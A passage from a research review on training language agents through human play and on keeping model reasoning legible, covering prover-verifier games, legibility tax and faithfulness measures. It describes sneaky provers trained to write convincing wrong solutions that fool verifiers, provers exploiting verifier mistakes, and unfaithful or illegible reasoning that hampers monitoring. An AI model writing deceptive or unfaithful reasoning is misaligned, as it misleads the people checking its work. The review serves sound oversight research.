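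A stronger safeguard is a frozen control, in which the researchers redeploy the first model alongside the latest one at the end of the study, without telling people which they have. If people have become better at the game, the first model's score should have risen too. The table gives success rates. Chen and colleagues count completed games as successes, while the others count single instructions or descriptions.

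| Study | Agent's role | First model, first round | First model, at the end | Final model, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | Speaker | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% |
| Suhr and Artzi | Listener | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| Gul and Artzi | Speaker | 52.0% | 54.6% | 78.1% |
| Gul and Artzi | Listener | 53.3% | 53.7% | 72.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Listener | 31% | 33% | 82% |

The first models barely improved, while the final ones did far better with the same people at the same time, so practice explains little of the gain in most of these studies. Suhr and Artzi found the largest practice effect and attribute roughly 20% of their improvement to it. That estimate is uncertain because they judged 400 instructions for the first agent's second deployment, which gives its 3.7-point rise a margin of error of about 4 points.

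The leaders had also changed their instructions. The share naming several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and the share mentioning an object such as a tree fell from 17.9% to 13.5%. An agent can therefore appear to get better at following instructions partly because people give it fewer hard ones.

Redeploying the first model as a control tests for general practice and for familiarity with that model's habits, but it can't detect familiarity with habits the model acquired later. Suppose the first model uses the human code, the final model has swapped two words, and regular players have learned the swap. The final model will score ten with regulars and eight with newcomers, but the first model will score ten with both, so the control will show no adaptation.

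Testing that would require new participants to play with the final model. Gul and Artzi kept the same group of workers and leave the effect of adding new ones to future research, as do Suhr and Artzi. Kojima and colleagues don't report such a test either. Learned habits seem unlikely to account for most of a gain like theirs, because the errors that disappeared included wrong cards and irrelevant landmarks, which familiarity would not fix. But these studies don't show how many points a newcomer would lose.

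### The cost of human play

| Study | Scope | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | 14 rounds, 1,445 games | $2,895 |
| Suhr and Artzi | 11 rounds, 3,368 games | $15,944 |
| Gul and Artzi | 4 rounds, four versions of the model | $12,980 |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 rounds for the best of six versions, 7,230 games | $11,180 |

Kojima and colleagues paid about 11 cents per instruction in total, and Suhr and Artzi paid about 34 cents, including payment for judging accuracy. At those prices, a million instructions would cost between $107,000 and $342,000.

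Time is the other constraint. Chen and colleagues collected their games over four weeks. Suhr and Artzi's agent combined the votes of ten networks, each of which took about 29 hours to train from scratch on one graphics processor. Even with ten processors, training a new agent between rounds took more than a day.

People also have to put up with the early models. Kojima and colleagues found in pilot tests that a poor starting model frustrated users, who then gave it little to learn from. Suhr and Artzi started one agent with only 2,114 recorded instructions. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but users rated 2% of its first-round games positively.

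For the same number of games, a system can learn as much from playing with people as from recordings of people, and nobody has to write or act out examples. Kojima and colleagues compared their system with one that received an equal amount of additional human-written instructions each round. The system trained through live play completed more tasks overall, but not consistently for plans with two or three cards. Suhr and Artzi made a similar comparison and found feedback and human demonstrations about equally useful.

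Simulated users would be cheaper, and a developer could use them between rounds of human play, with each human round correcting the simulator's errors. None of these studies tested this. Suhr and Artzi suggest that a simulator could further improve their agent, but it would not capture how real users adapt. The coupled model of Gul and Artzi comes closest to combining simulated and human feedback. Its listening component screens the draft descriptions, and people then decide whether the chosen one earns a reward.

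## Does training for a weaker reader keep a language model's reasoning legible?

In the studies of human play, a speaker lost reward when a person misunderstood it. A language model that writes out its reasoning faces no such penalty if training rewards only its final answer. Sullivan and Koller tested how this affects the written reasoning of three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B).

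Each model trained on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Some copies learned from written solutions, and others learned from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each combination of model and training method was run with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each piece of reasoning short at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small models, which had not seen the problem, then guessed the answer the reasoning was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

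| Model | Accuracy before training | After supervised training | After answer-only reward | Legibility after answer-only reward, compared with supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 32% | 23% | Lower |
| Gemma | 3% | 24% | 12% | Lower |
| Qwen | 61% | 63% | 79% | About the same |

The differences remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They suggest that drift occurs when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop after answering instead of inventing another question. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one dataset.

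The drift was also mild. In a problem about a $100 dog-grooming bill, the reward-trained Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100" and still reached the right discounted price. In another, it wrote "two fewer than 25" as 2 − 25 = 23. A person could follow both with a little effort, although the test had no human readers. Sullivan and Koller note that some larger models produce much less legible reasoning.

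### Must legible reasoning cost accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They think this suggests that developers can't keep reasoning legible without hurting performance on the hardest tasks, but they didn't test any remedies.

The proof doesn't establish that, because their measure of drift includes the final answer. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. A model gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, and always reasons exactly as people who reached the same answer do. Its drift is

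$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001}\approx 0.37$$

This figure grows without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even though a person could have written every sentence. Greater accuracy than people have therefore counts as drift under the theorem.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a model that reached right ones must have changed what the words mean. But a model could instead find a correct argument that people had missed and write it in plain English.

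Some practical evidence suggests a tradeoff between legibility and performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

### A small verifier and a sneaky prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired a large model, the prover, with a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover acts as the speaker, writing solutions to school maths problems, and the verifier acts as the listener, scoring how likely each solution is to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and started with light training on human-written maths.

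The training works in rounds:

1. Collect correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, and train the verifier to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. Freeze the verifier. For each problem, tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. Reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it scores highly.
4. Add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data.
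5. Reset both models to their starting parameters and go back to step 1.

In step 3, the reward for a solution z is

$$R(z)=\begin{cases}s\,V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here V′(z) is the verifier's score for z minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The sign s is +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 otherwise.

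With only a helpful prover and one frozen verifier, the prover could exploit the verifier's mistakes, as speakers did with frozen listeners. The sneaky prover is trained to find those mistakes, and the next verifier learns from them. The helpful prover then has to convince a verifier trained on many plausible but wrong solutions.

This depends on the two roles writing in similar ways. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to any solution unsuited to its role, and the helpful and sneaky provers developed distinct styles, which a verifier could learn to recognize instead of checking the maths. With the reward above, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly late in the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

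The verifier's size also matters. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, and training behaved similarly with verifiers up to about a sixtieth. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one prover, asked for the age of someone's father, rambled about "useful concepts" and answered 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read.

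Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

### The test with people

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and never learned whether their judgments were right. The researchers removed four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. They also excluded problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong, about a third in each round, so the results mainly concern problems of moderate difficulty.

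In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training for correctness alone made the solutions harder to judge. The prover began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from earlier in training.

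People judged solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of the prover-verifier game. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses by staying legible. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, but *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts them at 60% after training with the game and 80% after training for correctness alone, a tax of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the game keeps half of the improvement from correctness training, which would put the starting model near 40%.

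Training for legibility may not account for all of this loss of accuracy. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with different instructions, and the helpful one tended to get worse late in each round, possibly because the two shared parameters. Kirchner and colleagues also say they could have stopped correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. They did not compare the game with a correctness-trained model at the same 60% accuracy, a comparison that would show how much the verifier contributed.

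A tax this large can cancel the practical benefit. Suppose reviewers misjudge 15% of the legible solutions and 30% of the others, with the same error rate for right and wrong solutions. The 15% is invented, but the doubling roughly matches OpenAI's report. For every 100 problems, reviewers would accept:

| Solutions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, harder to judge | 56 | 6 |
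| 60% accurate, legible | 51 | 6 |
| 80% accurate, legible | 68 | 3 |

Reviewers catch a larger share of the legible model's mistakes, but it makes twice as many, so no fewer get past them here. The last row shows what developers could gain if they made the model legible without the extra mistakes.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the solution clearly. Kim and Lee did this by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator to turn its work into a solution a verifier would accept. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer. A sneaky translator wrote solutions supporting wrong answers, so the verifier still had to learn to detect them.

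The solver and translator were Llama models with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, they scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappears, but mainly because the translator is trained to copy the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The translator's value depends on whether its explanations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the explanations generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them with people.

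The ordinary game also did much worse than in the original study, with a tax of about 35 points. Kim and Lee suggest that this may be partly because its prover could not reason before writing the solution. If so, giving it private working space might recover part of the loss.

Other methods train one model and reward it when readers can continue its reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a method called *RLTR*, which cuts off the model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the partial reasoning to another model. The first model gets extra reward if the second reaches the correct answer.

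*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses several readers. Each continues the partial reasoning without seeing the writer's answer, and the writer's reward rises with the number of readers that reach the same answer. This resembles training against several simulated users, and it has the same weakness if all the readers share a habit that people lack.

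### Do small models and people find the same text clear?

A reader can succeed without following the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) notes that reasoning from one model may help another simply because it contains the answer. Even a text that a person can follow may leave out steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility (whether the user could follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer).

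Small models do at least tend to agree with one another about which models' reasoning is legible. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. They gave progressively longer portions of each piece to two weaker models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The two readers ranked the 12 writers similarly, with an average correlation of 0.90. The rankings also changed little when the researchers used only portions that came before the answer first appeared.

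Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models help weaker readers least, but their evidence is mixed. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but the ranks of the 12 models in their table give only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

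None of this shows that people would find the same texts clear. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked people to rate raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. They rated the summaries and explanations easier to understand than the raw text, and the algorithm's reasoning highest. A developer who wants a readable account may therefore do better to rewrite the reasoning than to show it directly.

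The contractors' results in Kirchner and colleagues' study remain the best evidence that training for a small reader can help people. But a simpler version of the game, in which the prover had no roles and earned reward only for convincing the verifier, produced no significant improvement in human judgments. That result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved or grown tired. The pilot is too weak to show that the roles were essential, but it is a reason not to assume that a tougher verifier always produces clearer text.

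### Readable and faithful reasoning

Text that satisfies a reader may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could recall that the answer to a problem is 45, then write a clear calculation that leads there.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the two properties separately. For faithfulness, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability it gives its final answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

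$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p_T)\big)$$

Bern(p) is a yes-or-no distribution with probability p of yes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two distributions are. A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer with almost none of the reasoning.

To measure readability, they removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. GPT-4o-mini was not a weak reader compared with the main writer, a Qwen model with three billion parameters.

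Yu and colleagues trained the writer on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix manipulation task, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to vague plans. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so the reasoning had probably contributed little.

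Reasoning can also affect the answer without showing a reader which parts matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) defined a step's importance as the change in expected reward from including it. They estimated this by sampling many continuations from the model, then trained another model to judge importance from the text. Training improved its judgments a lot on incorrect solutions, but they remained far from perfect on correct ones.

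Kim and Lee's translator is especially easy to criticize as unfaithful, because it writes its explanation after the solver has chosen an answer. They call the translator faithful when its final answer matches the solver's, but this doesn't test whether the steps match.

Kirchner and colleagues reply that a legible solution lets a reader check the answer, whether the model calculated it or remembered it. If Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, anyone can confirm that he is 45.

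This is a good reply when the text contains everything needed to check the answer, as a maths solution can. It is weaker for judgments that are hard to put into words, such as recognizing a face, which Kirchner and colleagues give as a limit of their method. It also doesn't help a reader predict how the model will handle the next problem. A model that remembers answers and one that calculates them could write identical solutions but perform very differently on an unfamiliar problem.

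Developers may not have to choose between the two properties. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for causal importance and sufficiency, both improved, and accuracy matched that of answer-only training. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning beforehand also improved both. These results come from small models and an automatic reader, but they suggest that legible reasoning does not always require the 20-point loss seen in the original game.
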